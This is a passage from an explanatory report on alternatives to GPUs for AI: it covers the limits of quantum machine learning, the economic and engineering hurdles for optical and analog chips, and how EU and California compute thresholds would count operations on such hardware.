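The usual way to find a gradient is the parameter-shift rule. The computer runs the circuit with θ raised by π/2, runs it again with θ lowered by π/2, and halves the difference between the outputs. In the example, this gives

(cos(1.2 + π/2) − cos(1.2 − π/2)) / 2 = −0.93

which is exactly the slope of the output at that point. But every parameter needs its own pair of circuits. A network with P parameters therefore takes about 2P circuits per update, as *Operator Learning with Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) notes, and each circuit needs many runs.

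Finding the gradients of a quantum model with a billion parameters takes 2 billion circuits, at two per parameter. Backpropagation finds a billion gradients in one backward pass. For a language model with a billion weights, the forward and backward passes together take about 6 microseconds per token on a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second.

Adding parameters usually makes the circuit longer too, so the total time grows with P². *On quantum backpropagation, information reuse, and cheating measurement collapse* (Abbas, King and colleagues, 2023) estimates this time for a 100-qubit machine that needs about a millisecond per parameterised operation. The table uses the paper's formula, leaving out repeated runs and logarithmic factors.

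| Parameters | Parameter-shift rule | If quantum circuits could match backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 1 second |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 10 seconds |
| 1 million | 32 years | 17 minutes |
| 1 billion | 32 million years | 12 days |

These times are for a single gradient, and a training run may need a million gradients. Splitting the circuits among many quantum computers would help, but even a billion machines would take days per gradient at this speed.

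Backpropagation takes little compute because it stores the results of each layer and reuses them. A quantum computer can't do this in general, because measuring an intermediate state disturbs it. Abbas and colleagues show that a similar model built from ordinary probabilities can use backpropagation, since reading its intermediate states doesn't disturb them, so randomness isn't the obstacle.

One of several partial remedies is to store many copies of a quantum state and measure them together gently enough to reuse them. Abbas and colleagues designed such a method, which reduces the number of quantum operations from about P² to about P. However, it needs a classical description of the state, and the resources needed to handle that description grow exponentially with the number of qubits.

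Another remedy is to restrict the circuit. *Backpropagation scaling in parameterised quantum circuits* (2023) describes circuits whose gates can run in any order without changing the result, so the computer can estimate many gradients at once. On a 16-qubit toy problem, this cut the computation needed for training about a hundredfold, with competitive accuracy. But *Trade-off between Gradient Measurement Efficiency and Expressivity in Deep Quantum Neural Networks* (2024) finds that circuits whose gradients take fewer measurements to estimate can represent fewer functions.

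A third option is to train the circuit in a classical simulation. *Backpropagating Pauli Propagation* (Lin, Granet and colleagues, from the company Quantinuum, 2026) presents a form of backpropagation for this purpose. It needs far less memory than standard backpropagation because it can run the simulated circuit in reverse instead of storing every step. Training in simulation works well if the simulation is accurate enough, but classical computers then do the training.

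### Barren plateaus

Gradients that take little computation would still be of little use if they were too small to measure. This problem arises in a barren plateau, where the loss is almost flat nearly everywhere and becomes exponentially flatter as the number of qubits grows.

Suppose each of n qubits has its own trainable angle, and the network multiplies the n measurement results together. Its output is

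cos θ₁ × cos θ₂ × … × cos θₙ

The gradient is a product of factors that are usually well below 1 in size, so it is tiny. For random angles, the typical gradient with n qubits is 2^(−n/2), or about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for 50 qubits. Distinguishing this from zero takes around 10¹⁵ runs, which would take 36 years for one parameter at a million runs a second.

Whether the circuit is trainable can depend on what it measures. If the network averages the 50 results instead of multiplying them, the typical gradient is 0.014, and about 5,000 runs are enough.

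In deeper circuits, the gates mix the qubits so thoroughly that this remedy stops working. Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) explain the general cause in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* The loss measures the overlap between the input state and the measurement, after accounting for the circuit's effect on the measurement. For n qubits, each is a mathematical object with about 4ⁿ entries. Two objects this large almost always have a tiny overlap unless they are specially related, just as two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

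### Trainable but easy to simulate

A circuit can avoid barren plateaus if only a small part of this huge space affects its output. Cerezo and colleagues argue that a classical computer can often simulate just that part, which would make the quantum neural network unnecessary.

In the 50-qubit example, averaging the results avoids the plateau, but each result depends on only one angle, so a pocket calculator could compute it. Circuits that link their qubits can be easy to simulate for a similar reason. If a circuit has five layers and each gate connects two neighbours, a measurement of one qubit depends on at most 10 qubits. Simulating those qubits takes only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, amplitudes, even if the circuit has thousands of qubits.

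Cerezo and colleagues examined 11 families of circuits with proofs that they avoid barren plateaus, and found a way to simulate the loss function of each on a classical computer. Some of these simulations first need measurements from a quantum computer, for example when the input is a quantum state that no classical computer can calculate. After that, the training can run on classical hardware.

This is strong evidence against the most common designs, but it doesn't rule out every quantum neural network. The same researchers constructed a trainable circuit, based on a problem from cryptography, that should be hard to simulate. They call it highly contrived, and *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026) finds no practical use for such circuits in machine learning.

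A more promising reply is that training might start from well-chosen angles in a small region with large gradients. Proofs about average behaviour give little information about such regions. Some simulations that are "easy" in theory could also take too much computation in practice, so a quantum computer could still have a smaller advantage. Finally, being able to simulate a circuit's loss on a classical computer doesn't always mean you can sample from the circuit on one, so a circuit could be trained classically and still need a quantum computer to run.

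*Quantum Deep Learning* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an unresolved trade-off between making circuits able to represent useful functions, trainable and hard to simulate. Larger machines may reveal designs that do better than theory predicts, as happened with ordinary neural networks. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers can test only small quantum models until such machines exist, which puts quantum machine learning at a disadvantage in finding these designs.

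### Comparisons with ordinary models

Most of the evidence so far comes from small models. In 2024, Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld tested 12 quantum models on 160 datasets. Ordinary models with no special tuning outperformed the quantum classifiers, according to the summary in *Matched but Not Better* (2026).

More recent tests have not reversed this result:

- Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning*, compared seven quantum models with classical counterparts. The quantum models did not surpass them in overall accuracy, training time or the stability of what they learned by trial and error. They did show some promise in filtering noise and limiting false positives.
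- *Benchmarking Quantum and Classical Machine Learning Models on Oncological Data* (2026) found no evidence of a quantum advantage on several kinds of cancer data. It used classical networks that software had optimised automatically, which is a demanding standard. The work comes from a quantum computing company, Cascade Quantum, so a bias against quantum models is unlikely.
- *Matched but Not Better* used six clinical datasets and gave both kinds of model the same inputs. It tested whether their performance was actually equivalent, since a small study can fail to find a difference that exists. The quantum models matched the classical ones but did not beat them.

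These studies make it unlikely that current quantum models have a general advantage on small, ordinary datasets. They are much weaker evidence about future machines with thousands of logical qubits.

### A quantum adapter for a language model

In 2026, the Spanish company Multiverse Computing connected a quantum computer to a widely used language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters*, left its 8 billion weights unchanged and inserted an adapter with 6,144 new parameters into one layer. The adapter works as follows:

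1. It divides the layer's 4,096 input numbers into 1,024 groups of four.
2. For each group, it loads the four numbers as the amplitudes of two qubits.
3. It rotates this state using six trained parameters.
4. It measures the qubits 8,192 times and uses the frequencies of the four possible results to estimate the sizes of the new amplitudes.
5. Measurement doesn't reveal whether an amplitude is positive or negative, so the adapter copies the signs from the original numbers.

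The researchers trained the adapter entirely on GPUs, using a collection of about 2 billion tokens. The adapter lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next word, from 8.877 to 8.752, or 1.4%. The researchers also calculated this improvement on classical hardware, because testing so much text on the quantum computer would have been too expensive. A simulation with realistic noise gave a perplexity of 8.759.

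IBM's 156-qubit machine ran the trained adapter while the model answered sample questions. The adapted model correctly said that all the giant planets have rings, for example, while the original chose only Saturn. But the researchers selected these examples because the adapter had helped. On broader tests of knowledge, the two versions scored within one percentage point of each other.

The quantum step was slow. The first-token rotations took just over three minutes, but on a classical computer they amount to about 16,000 multiplications, which is trivial even for a phone. A full run took 4 hours and 24 minutes.

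The researchers did not test a classical adapter of equal size on Llama, but they did try an unrestricted matrix with 16.8 million parameters, which lowered perplexity by 3.3%. The closest they came to a fair comparison was on SmolLM2, a much smaller model that they had compressed. With about 4 million parameters, ordinary matrices reached a perplexity of 32.5, while rotations suitable for a quantum computer reached 32.9. With about 8 million, the figures were 31.4 and 32.1. The ordinary matrices were therefore slightly better at nearly equal size, and we have no reason to credit the improvement in Llama to quantum effects.

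Aizpurua and colleagues don't claim a computational advantage. They compare their work to an early experiment that factored the number 15, which was useless as arithmetic but showed that a quantum algorithm could run on real hardware. They expect larger circuits to provide the benefit. A 10-qubit circuit with 2,000 parameters can perform a rotation that would take about 524,000 parameters to specify in their current format.

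That argument has a gap, because a classical computer could store the same 2,000 parameters and easily simulate 10 qubits. Only a much larger circuit would need quantum hardware, and at that size the problems with gradients would become serious. Noise is a more immediate limit. In simulations of SmolLM2, moving from two-qubit to three-qubit rotations raised perplexity about 35-fold, and with four-qubit rotations the model produced random tokens.

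The experiment is best understood as a demonstration of inference, which is how Multiverse Computing (2026) describes it in its announcement. Live Science wrongly credits the quantum computer with the training in its headline, *Scientists trained an AI model using an IBM quantum computer*.

### Generating samples with 68 qubits

Huang, Broughton and colleagues at Google also trained their models classically, but chose a task that should eventually require a quantum computer. In *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (2025), the task was to learn a probability distribution over bit strings and then generate new strings from it.

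In one experiment, researchers chose settings for a quantum circuit, generated training examples from them, and had a classical algorithm recover the settings to within 0.001. The training examples included some inputs that make the circuit's behaviour simple enough to learn from and others that make its outputs hard for a classical computer to generate. A quantum processor with up to 68 qubits then generated new samples for the hardest input.

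As the problem grew, the quantum model reproduced the distribution much better than a transformer and a set of decision trees trained on the same examples. The test gave the quantum model a large advantage, because a circuit of the same type had produced the data, while the transformer had to learn that structure from the examples.

The largest experiment reused the processor's 68 qubits over 12 steps, which made it equivalent to a shallow circuit with 816 qubits. The researchers don't expect this size to be beyond classical computers, and a better simulator might be able to reproduce it. Their claim of an advantage over classical computers relies on data from an earlier 67-qubit experiment. They calculated that this experiment corresponds to a shallow circuit with 34,304 qubits, whose settings could be learned from about a million examples.

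The result matters in theory because it shows that a model can be easy to train and still hard to run on a classical computer, one of the exceptions Cerezo and colleagues allow. It is much less relevant to language models, because nobody has shown that text or images follow distributions of this kind. Huang and colleagues leave finding practical examples to future research.

### Uses that suit quantum computers

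Simulating molecules and materials is a more natural task for quantum computers. For example, a magnetic material might have 50 atoms, each acting as a tiny magnet that can point up or down. An exact description needs 2⁵⁰ amplitudes, or about 10¹⁵. At 8 bytes each, they would fill the memory of roughly 31,000 Rubin GPUs, and every 10 extra atoms would multiply this by about 1,000. A quantum computer can represent each atom with one qubit. The task also largely avoids the problems of loading data and reading out results, because the input is a short description of the forces between the atoms and the answer may be a single number, such as an energy.

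Classical approximations remain strong competitors to quantum computers. Cerezo and colleagues note that these approximations have efficiently reproduced some quantum experiments by exploiting hidden simplicity in the physics. Quantum computers will be most useful for problems where such approximations fail.

Machine learning can also reduce the computation that quantum simulations need. In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues learned a quantum circuit that could replace a much longer one. They trained small pieces separately, which avoids barren plateaus, and joined them using extra qubits. The circuit used 20 qubits for the simulated system and 20 extra ones, and it stayed accurate for short and very long simulated times. The researchers had designed the system to allow this shortcut, so it is unclear how often real materials do.

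Learning from quantum data, such as the state of a molecule or the output of a quantum sensor, has the best theoretical support. An ordinary instrument measures each copy of an unknown state separately, but a quantum computer can store copies and measure them jointly. Abbas and colleagues give the example of predicting every result from a standard set of measurements on n qubits. Separate measurements need at least about 2ⁿ copies, while joint measurements need a number roughly proportional to n. For 40 qubits, that means around a trillion copies versus a small multiple of 40, though high accuracy raises both numbers.

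*A Primer on Quantum Machine Learning* (Chang and Cerezo, 2025) reports that quantum methods have already measurably improved how experiments extract information from quantum data. Gundlach and colleagues accept this advantage but doubt that it will carry over to language or images. It may mainly benefit physics and chemistry.

Quantum computers could also produce training data for ordinary models. A quantum computer might calculate the properties of a few thousand molecules, and a neural network on GPUs could learn from them to predict the properties of millions more. Cerezo and colleagues suggest a similar approach, where a quantum device takes measurements first and a classical computer then does the learning, with backpropagation available as usual. They also suggest, but have not yet tested, using the quantum device to take new measurements to correct the classical model if it becomes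 unreliable during training.

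## What would a new technology have to do to displace GPUs?

Even if an optical or analog chip could multiply matrices using almost no energy, it would be only one part of a computer. It would also need software, factories, memory and models that suit it, and it would have to compete with GPUs that improve every year. Most of these requirements are easier to meet for inference than for training.

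### The limit on overall gains

Amdahl's law, a standard rule in computer engineering, gives the overall gain when only one part of a system improves. If matrix multiplication uses a share f of the energy and a new chip does it s times as efficiently, the whole system becomes more efficient by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If multiplication used no energy, overall energy efficiency would improve by a factor of 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of energy now spent on multiplication. That factor would be 2 for f = 0.5 and 10 for f = 0.9. With a chip that multiplied ten times as efficiently, a more realistic aim, the factors would be 1.8 and 5.3.

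*Programmable photonics enabled by ferroionic two-dimensional materials* (Dushaq, Tamalampudi and colleagues, 2026) says that multiplying matrices takes about 90% of the computing resources in neural networks. Its share of the energy can be lower, because moving data also takes energy. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) broke down the energy of one large matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's B200 GPU. Moving data used 17.9% of it, so cutting only the rest could have reduced the total by a factor of at most 5.6. A training run also includes steps that the test left out, such as optimizer updates and communication between GPUs.

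The B200 moved this data while it was calculating, so the movement caused no waiting. But the chip was running at its 1,000-watt limit, where a task takes roughly as long as its energy divided by the power, so the energy used to move data still slowed the GPU. When the researchers rewrote the program to move less data, it ran 5.2% faster than the best version in NVIDIA's library.

The table shows how much energy an older GPU, the A100, uses for different tasks. The figures are from *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which combines them into a model of training and inference.

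| Task | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation in a matrix multiplication | 0.7 pJ |
| One 16-bit operation of another kind | 13 pJ |
| Reading one byte from the main on-chip cache | 38 pJ |
| Reading one byte from the GPU's separate memory | 105 pJ |
| Sending one byte to another GPU | 64 pJ |

A faster or more efficient multiplier improves only the first row. Fetching one 16-bit number from the separate memory takes as much energy as 300 of those operations.

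Karfakis and colleagues also simulated upgrades to a group of 64 A100s training a model with 70 billion weights. Doubling the speed of matrix multiplication, the memory bandwidth or the memory capacity saved at most 6% of the energy if nothing else changed. When they also changed how they divided the work, doubling the memory capacity saved the most, 28%. They could then split the model into fewer parts, and the GPUs could keep more intermediate results instead of recomputing them.

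Splitting a model across chips also uses energy. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) ran the same 8-billion-weight model on different numbers of GPUs. Energy use barely changed between one GPU and two but rose significantly with more, because the GPUs spent more time communicating. A rival technology with little memory per chip would have to split models into many more parts.

Amdahl's limit applies when only the multiplier changes. A new technology could do better by also reducing data movement, as in-memory computing does by keeping the weights in place. Larger tasks can also help. In *LightMat-HP* (2026), a partly optical system's efficiency rose from 1.2 billion to 39 billion operations per joule as the matrices grew from 16×16 to 1,024×1,024, but its converters and other interface electronics still used most of the power.

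### A moving target

A rival also has to beat the GPUs on sale when it is ready, not those on sale when its design begins. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that the efficiency of leading AI chips rises by 40% a year, doubling about every two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, or 29% a year. It also reports that the B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020. That is a gain of about 32% a year, so the true rate may be closer to 29% than to 40%.

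Performance per dollar has improved faster. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that it grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Chips bought in 2024 offered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more than those bought in 2024.

If a rival starts with a lead of L and GPUs improve by a fraction g each year, the lead after t years is

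L / (1 + g)^t

Designing a new chip typically takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million, according to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020). An unfamiliar technology also needs new software and manufacturing methods, so four years is a reasonable assumption. The table shows how much of a tenfold lead over GPUs would remain after that time.

| Yearly improvement of GPUs | Lead after four years |
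|---|---|
| 29% (performance per watt, lower estimate) | 3.6 |
| 40% (performance per watt, higher estimate) | 2.6 |
| 49% (performance per dollar) | 2.0 |

At 40% a year, the lead would disappear in just under seven years. The calculation assumes the complete system starts out ten times better. If only the multiplication were ten times as efficient and f were 0.9, the initial lead of 5.3 would shrink to 1.4. With f = 0.5, the rival would end up using about twice as much energy as the GPUs.

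These estimates may understate rivals' prospects, since rivals could also improve their designs during those four years. GPUs may also lose one source of progress, the switch to less precise numbers. Chip designers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. But NVIDIA could respond to a rival by cutting its prices. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's GB300, partly because Epoch AI counts what Google pays to have the chip made, while the GB300's price includes NVIDIA's large profit margin. A new chip with only twice the performance per dollar of a GPU could lose its advantage if NVIDIA lowered its prices.

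### Software

Developers usually program NVIDIA's GPUs with CUDA, software that the company has built up over about 20 years. Switching to another chip takes work even when the new chip is also digital. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* tells customers not to expect good performance right away from a model developed on a different chip, because experienced developers design models around their hardware. An analog chip would also need tools to handle noise and calibrate each device.

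AI is lowering this barrier because language models can now translate GPU programs for other hardware. *We wouldn't build a GPU today*, a commentary on new kinds of computers, argues that this is weakening NVIDIA's hold on its customers. It also warns that a chip with better physics will still fail if it has no compiler, debugger or second supplier.

Google has shown that a company can succeed without CUDA. Shipments of its TPUs reached about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as 2 million of NVIDIA's H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But Google develops large models itself, so it had a guaranteed customer. TPUs also do exact digital arithmetic, so their success doesn't show that developers would accept an analog chip.

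### Factories and memory

Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work well enough to sell. GPU makers improve it by switching off faulty units. On the B200 that Liu and colleagues examined, some groups of processing units had 20 working units and others had 18.

This is harder in an analog chip whose signals pass through many components in a row. If a core has a million components, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being faulty, only 37% of cores would have no faults. Training can compensate for some faults, but then each chip may need its own weights.

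New materials can make the problem worse. Dushaq and colleagues propose storing optical weights in a crystal whose copper ions move when engineers apply a voltage. The ions stay in place without power and can take many positions, which allows many weight values. But small defects affect how the ions move, so the same voltage can produce different weights on different devices. The most stable settings are also the slowest to change, which is a serious drawback for training, though it matters little for inference.

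A successful rival would then have to expand production quickly. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and the computing power of chips sold each quarter has since grown about 2.5-fold a year. Neurophos expects to ship only thousands of chips at first.

Many rivals would also need high-bandwidth memory, the fast, scarce kind that GPUs use. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it. Epoch AI calls it the most expensive component of an AI chip and perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. An optical core would need similar memory, so its maker would have to compete with NVIDIA for supplies.

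Other memory can sometimes replace high-bandwidth memory in inference. Karfakis and colleagues simulated a large language model on systems with different kinds of memory but the same bandwidth. GDDR7, which sits on the circuit board, used 1.4 times as much energy per bit as high-bandwidth memory. But the GDDR7 system could hold more memory and therefore serve more users at once. When each user could accept fewer than 20 tokens a second, it produced up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule.

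### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had developed backpropagation and the main network design for image recognition by the end of the 1980s, but the ordinary processors of the time could not fetch data fast enough to train deep networks. The field advanced rapidly only after researchers started using GPUs, which had been developed for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, researchers did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

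GPUs may now be holding back ideas that run poorly on them. Capsule networks, a design for computer vision, include unusual operations that run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. Wright and colleagues attribute much of the transformer's success to how well its calculations suit GPUs, so it is somewhat unfair to judge a new chip only by how well it runs a transformer.

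Researchers can redesign models for new hardware, as they already have for the spiking and analog systems described earlier. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new machines before they are widely available, which would also create demand for the machines. But for developers to adopt it, a new model design has to match the best models at large scale. Until the new hardware exists, researchers can test this only on GPUs, which may run the design badly.

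GPUs avoided this problem because gamers had already paid for their development. AI computers of the 1980s had no such market. Thinking Machines, which made one of the best known, went bankrupt after it lost its funding from the US military's research agency. Optical processors may have a better chance if they can first earn money in telecommunications or cameras.

Designing a chip for today's models is also risky because models can change before it is ready. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) says that hardware takes two to three years to develop, while algorithms change in weeks or months. Zhu and colleagues explain that interferometer meshes, for example, suited early image networks but not attention, which then became central to AI. A chip designer can reduce this risk by supporting matrix multiplication in general, but a more flexible chip is usually less efficient.

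### Why inference is the likelier way in

Inference avoids the hardest demands of training. The weights stay fixed, low precision is often enough and the chips exchange no gradients. A small company can sell one server that runs one popular model, while a training system has to work reliably across thousands of chips for weeks. Customers can also try a new inference chip on a small share of their users and go back to GPUs if it doesn't work well.

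The market for inference is large and growing. Deloitte estimated that inference accounted for a third of AI computing in 2023, half in 2025 and two-thirds in 2026, according to *We wouldn't build a GPU today*. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. So buyers have a reason to try unfamiliar suppliers.

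NVIDIA's Rubin GPU can do five times as much arithmetic for inference as the previous generation but has less than three times the memory bandwidth. A rival that avoids fetching the weights from memory can exploit this weakness without better arithmetic.

However, the performance that a new technology would have to match is rising even faster in inference. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI. Existing suppliers can also buy new ideas, as NVIDIA did when it paid $20 billion for Groq's inference technology, which it now sells alongside its GPUs.

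### Models built into hardware

The most specialized inference chips can run only one model. The startup Taalas has wired the weights of Llama 3.1 8B permanently into a digital chip called HC1. Wright and colleagues report that the chip produces around 10,000 tokens a second for each user, about ten times as fast as GPUs running the same model, and uses about a tenth of the power.

Fixed weights save space as well as energy. A rewritable memory cell may be more than ten times as large as a read-only one, and rewriting needs extra circuits. But fixing the weights doesn't reduce the computation attention requires or the memory it needs for earlier text.

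In April 2026, Wright and colleagues proposed going much further with "physical foundation models", in which the structure of a material would hold the weights and the material's natural behaviour would do most or all of the network's calculation. Their main example is a glass tube, about a metre long and a millimetre wide, with a trillion weights. A device at one end encodes the input as pulses of light. The pulses interact with tiny variations in the glass as they travel, and detectors at the far end read the answer. The pulses must be intense enough to make the glass respond nonlinearly, which allows the tube to act as many layers instead of one.

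They estimate that each pass would use 100 microjoules, compared with 1 joule on GPUs. Their GPU figure assumes 1 pJ per weight. At the 0.29 pJ per MAC estimated earlier for Rubin, the advantage would fall from 10,000-fold to about 2,900-fold, which would still easily exceed four years of GPU progress. But nobody has built such a device, and the researchers warn that their estimates for the surrounding electronics could be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

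Permanent weights also become outdated. Developers release new versions of the leading models about once a year, and the proposal is to make new hardware as often. Hooker cites a rule that hardware pays for itself only if it stays in use for more than three years. Hardware with a fixed model would therefore have to be very cheap to make, or do a job that doesn't need the latest model, such as controlling a household appliance.

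Neither approach removes the need to train a model elsewhere. Taalas started with weights that Meta had already trained. The makers of a glass tube would have to know its weights before manufacturing it, and changing them would mean making another tube. If such devices made very large models cheap to run, they could increase demand for GPUs to train them. Wright and colleagues think devices with 10¹⁵ weights are plausible, but acknowledge that nobody would adopt the hardware if training models for it were infeasible. Training a conventional model of that size on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 2,000 times as much computation as the example run in the first section.

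### Forecasts and roadmaps

Researchers mostly expect specialised uses to come first. In 2023, McMahon predicted that if an optical processor outperformed an electronic one, it would probably do so first with inputs that already arrived as light. The ACCEL image classifier, published the same year, fits this prediction. Quantum computers will almost certainly remain uncompetitive at matrix multiplication until after 2050, according to the 2025 forecast described earlier.

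Companies are more optimistic about dates but claim only a modest role for their chips. Q.ANT and Neurophos, which are aiming for 2027 and 2028, both intend their chips to work with GPUs. Normal Computing and Extropic, which use random electrical fluctuations to generate samples, say they could cut energy use by up to 1,000-fold on selected tasks. *We wouldn't build a GPU today* describes these figures as closer to goals than measurements. None of these companies has set a date for training a large language model without GPUs.

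AI-run research could make all these forecasts too cautious. Zhu and colleagues describe AI tools that simulate optical components quickly or work backwards from a desired behaviour to a suitable shape. AI agents have also calibrated a small optical network and designed leaner quantum circuits, as described earlier. These results are evidence that AI can speed up design and programming, but not yet that it can shorten the path from a new idea to a working product. Factories still have to make each test chip, and engineers still have to test how long it lasts.

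AI can also produce overly optimistic estimates. Wright and colleagues considered electronic versions of their physical models and found that both people and AI agents could reach promising results by choosing convenient assumptions. For one design, estimates of the energy needed ranged from proportional to the width of the matrix to proportional to the fourth power of that width. They left these estimates out of their main comparison.

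Faster research would help GPU designers too. If GPUs improve by 40% a year, a rival's tenfold lead in efficiency would shrink to 2.6-fold over four years of development. If AI cut the development time to two years, the lead would shrink only to 5.1-fold. But if AI also helped GPUs double in efficiency every year, the lead would shrink to 2.5-fold in those two years, about the same as without AI.

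## Which rules on computing power assume today's chips?

Most rules on computing power count operations, and their definitions describe arithmetic on digital chips. Regulators could count an optical processor's work by the digital calculation it replaces. Spiking and quantum computers are harder to fit into these definitions, and the US has written separate export controls for quantum computers.

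### Why governments regulate computing power

Compute governance means regulating AI by measuring, restricting or monitoring the computing power used to build and run it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that four properties make computing power easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models, which people can easily copy:

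- It is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.
- It is excludable, because a chip is a physical object that a supplier can refuse to sell.
- It is quantifiable, because developers can measure and report it, and others can check the figures.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, with a few companies dominating chip design, manufacturing and the machines that print the finest circuits.

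Governments could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, direct resources towards beneficial uses and enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues also warn that doing so could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. They advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone and to periodically review which technologies they control.

The argument also depends on computing power being a reasonable guide to what a model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, finds that this link has weakened as developers gain more from methods applied after the main training run. The study still describes training compute as the best measure available before a model's release, and suggests using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny.

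### Training thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The EU AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this level could pose a "systemic risk". The model's developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

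California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Large developers whose models exceed it must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and assess catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The example run in the first section, at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the EU threshold but below California's.

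The two laws define an operation differently. The EU law counts any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, according to the European Commission's *Article 3*. These are real numbers that computers typically represent by an integer and an exponent. Read literally, the definition excludes arithmetic on plain integers, which many neuromorphic chips use. California's law counts "integer or floating-point operations", so it includes this arithmetic.

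Neither definition mentions analog quantities. When an optical processor multiplies by dimming a beam, the light contains neither an integer nor a floating-point number.

In practice, developers estimate the total. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) let them use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%, and describe two. One uses the number of weights and training tokens, as in the formula C = 6ND. The other uses the hardware:

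C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of "GPUs or other hardware units", L is the training time in seconds, H is each unit's peak speed and U is the share of that speed it achieves. An operation counts the same at any precision. About 130 Rubin GPUs running at half their peak 8-bit speed would reach the EU threshold in 100 days. At half their peak 16-bit speed, it would take about 580. Lightmatter's optical processor has a peak speed of 65.5 trillion operations a second, so it would take about 35,000 of them running at half that speed to reach the threshold in the same time. The formula works for an optical processor as long as its maker states its speed in equivalent digital operations, as optical companies already do.

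The EU also has ways to deal with hardware that makes the count of operations unreliable. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the number of weights and the size of the dataset among the factors the Commission must consider. The law also requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, and gives "increased hardware efficiency" as one possible reason.

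California relies more on its legislature to update its rules. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes each year under SB 53, but lawmakers have to adopt them. The state is still working out how to apply the law, and in *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect its choices to affect AI governance elsewhere.

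### Counting operations on other machines

Suppose an optical core multiplies 1,000 inputs by a 1,000×1,000 matrix. It performs a million multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), which would take 2 million FLOP on a digital chip. Under a very literal reading of the EU definition, only the 1,000 numbers the electronics load and the 1,000 they store might count, since each of these could be an "assignment". That gives 2,000 operations, a thousandth of the digital total.

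The choice between counting literal operations and counting their digital equivalent could decide whether the law applies. If such cores did all the matrix multiplication in the example run, the digital equivalent would still be 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the literal count would fall to about 6 × 10²², far below either threshold. The digital equivalent is the better measure because the same model trained on the same data should face the same rules whatever hardware its developer uses.

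Counting equivalent digital operations works less well for analog devices that don't copy a digital calculation step by step. In equilibrium propagation, for example, a circuit settles physically into a stable state. A digital simulation of that process might take ten steps or thousands, depending on its method and accuracy, so the operation count would vary too.

For spiking networks, the number of additions depends on how often the neurons fire. In both examples from the neuromorphic section, the neuron has 4,096 inputs. A conventional neuron of that size needs 4,096 MACs, or 8,192 FLOP. The quiet spiking version performs 164 additions and the busy one 26,214. Both count as 8,192 FLOP by digital equivalent, but by actual additions the busy one's count is about 160 times as large.

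Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations a machine actually performs, which leaves out inactive weights in networks that use only some of their weights at a time. This seems reasonable for a mixture of experts, whose designers decide in advance how many weights each token will use. In a spiking network, though, activity can change during training, so a developer might not know the total until the run was nearly over. The EU threshold is most useful if developers can estimate the total before they start.

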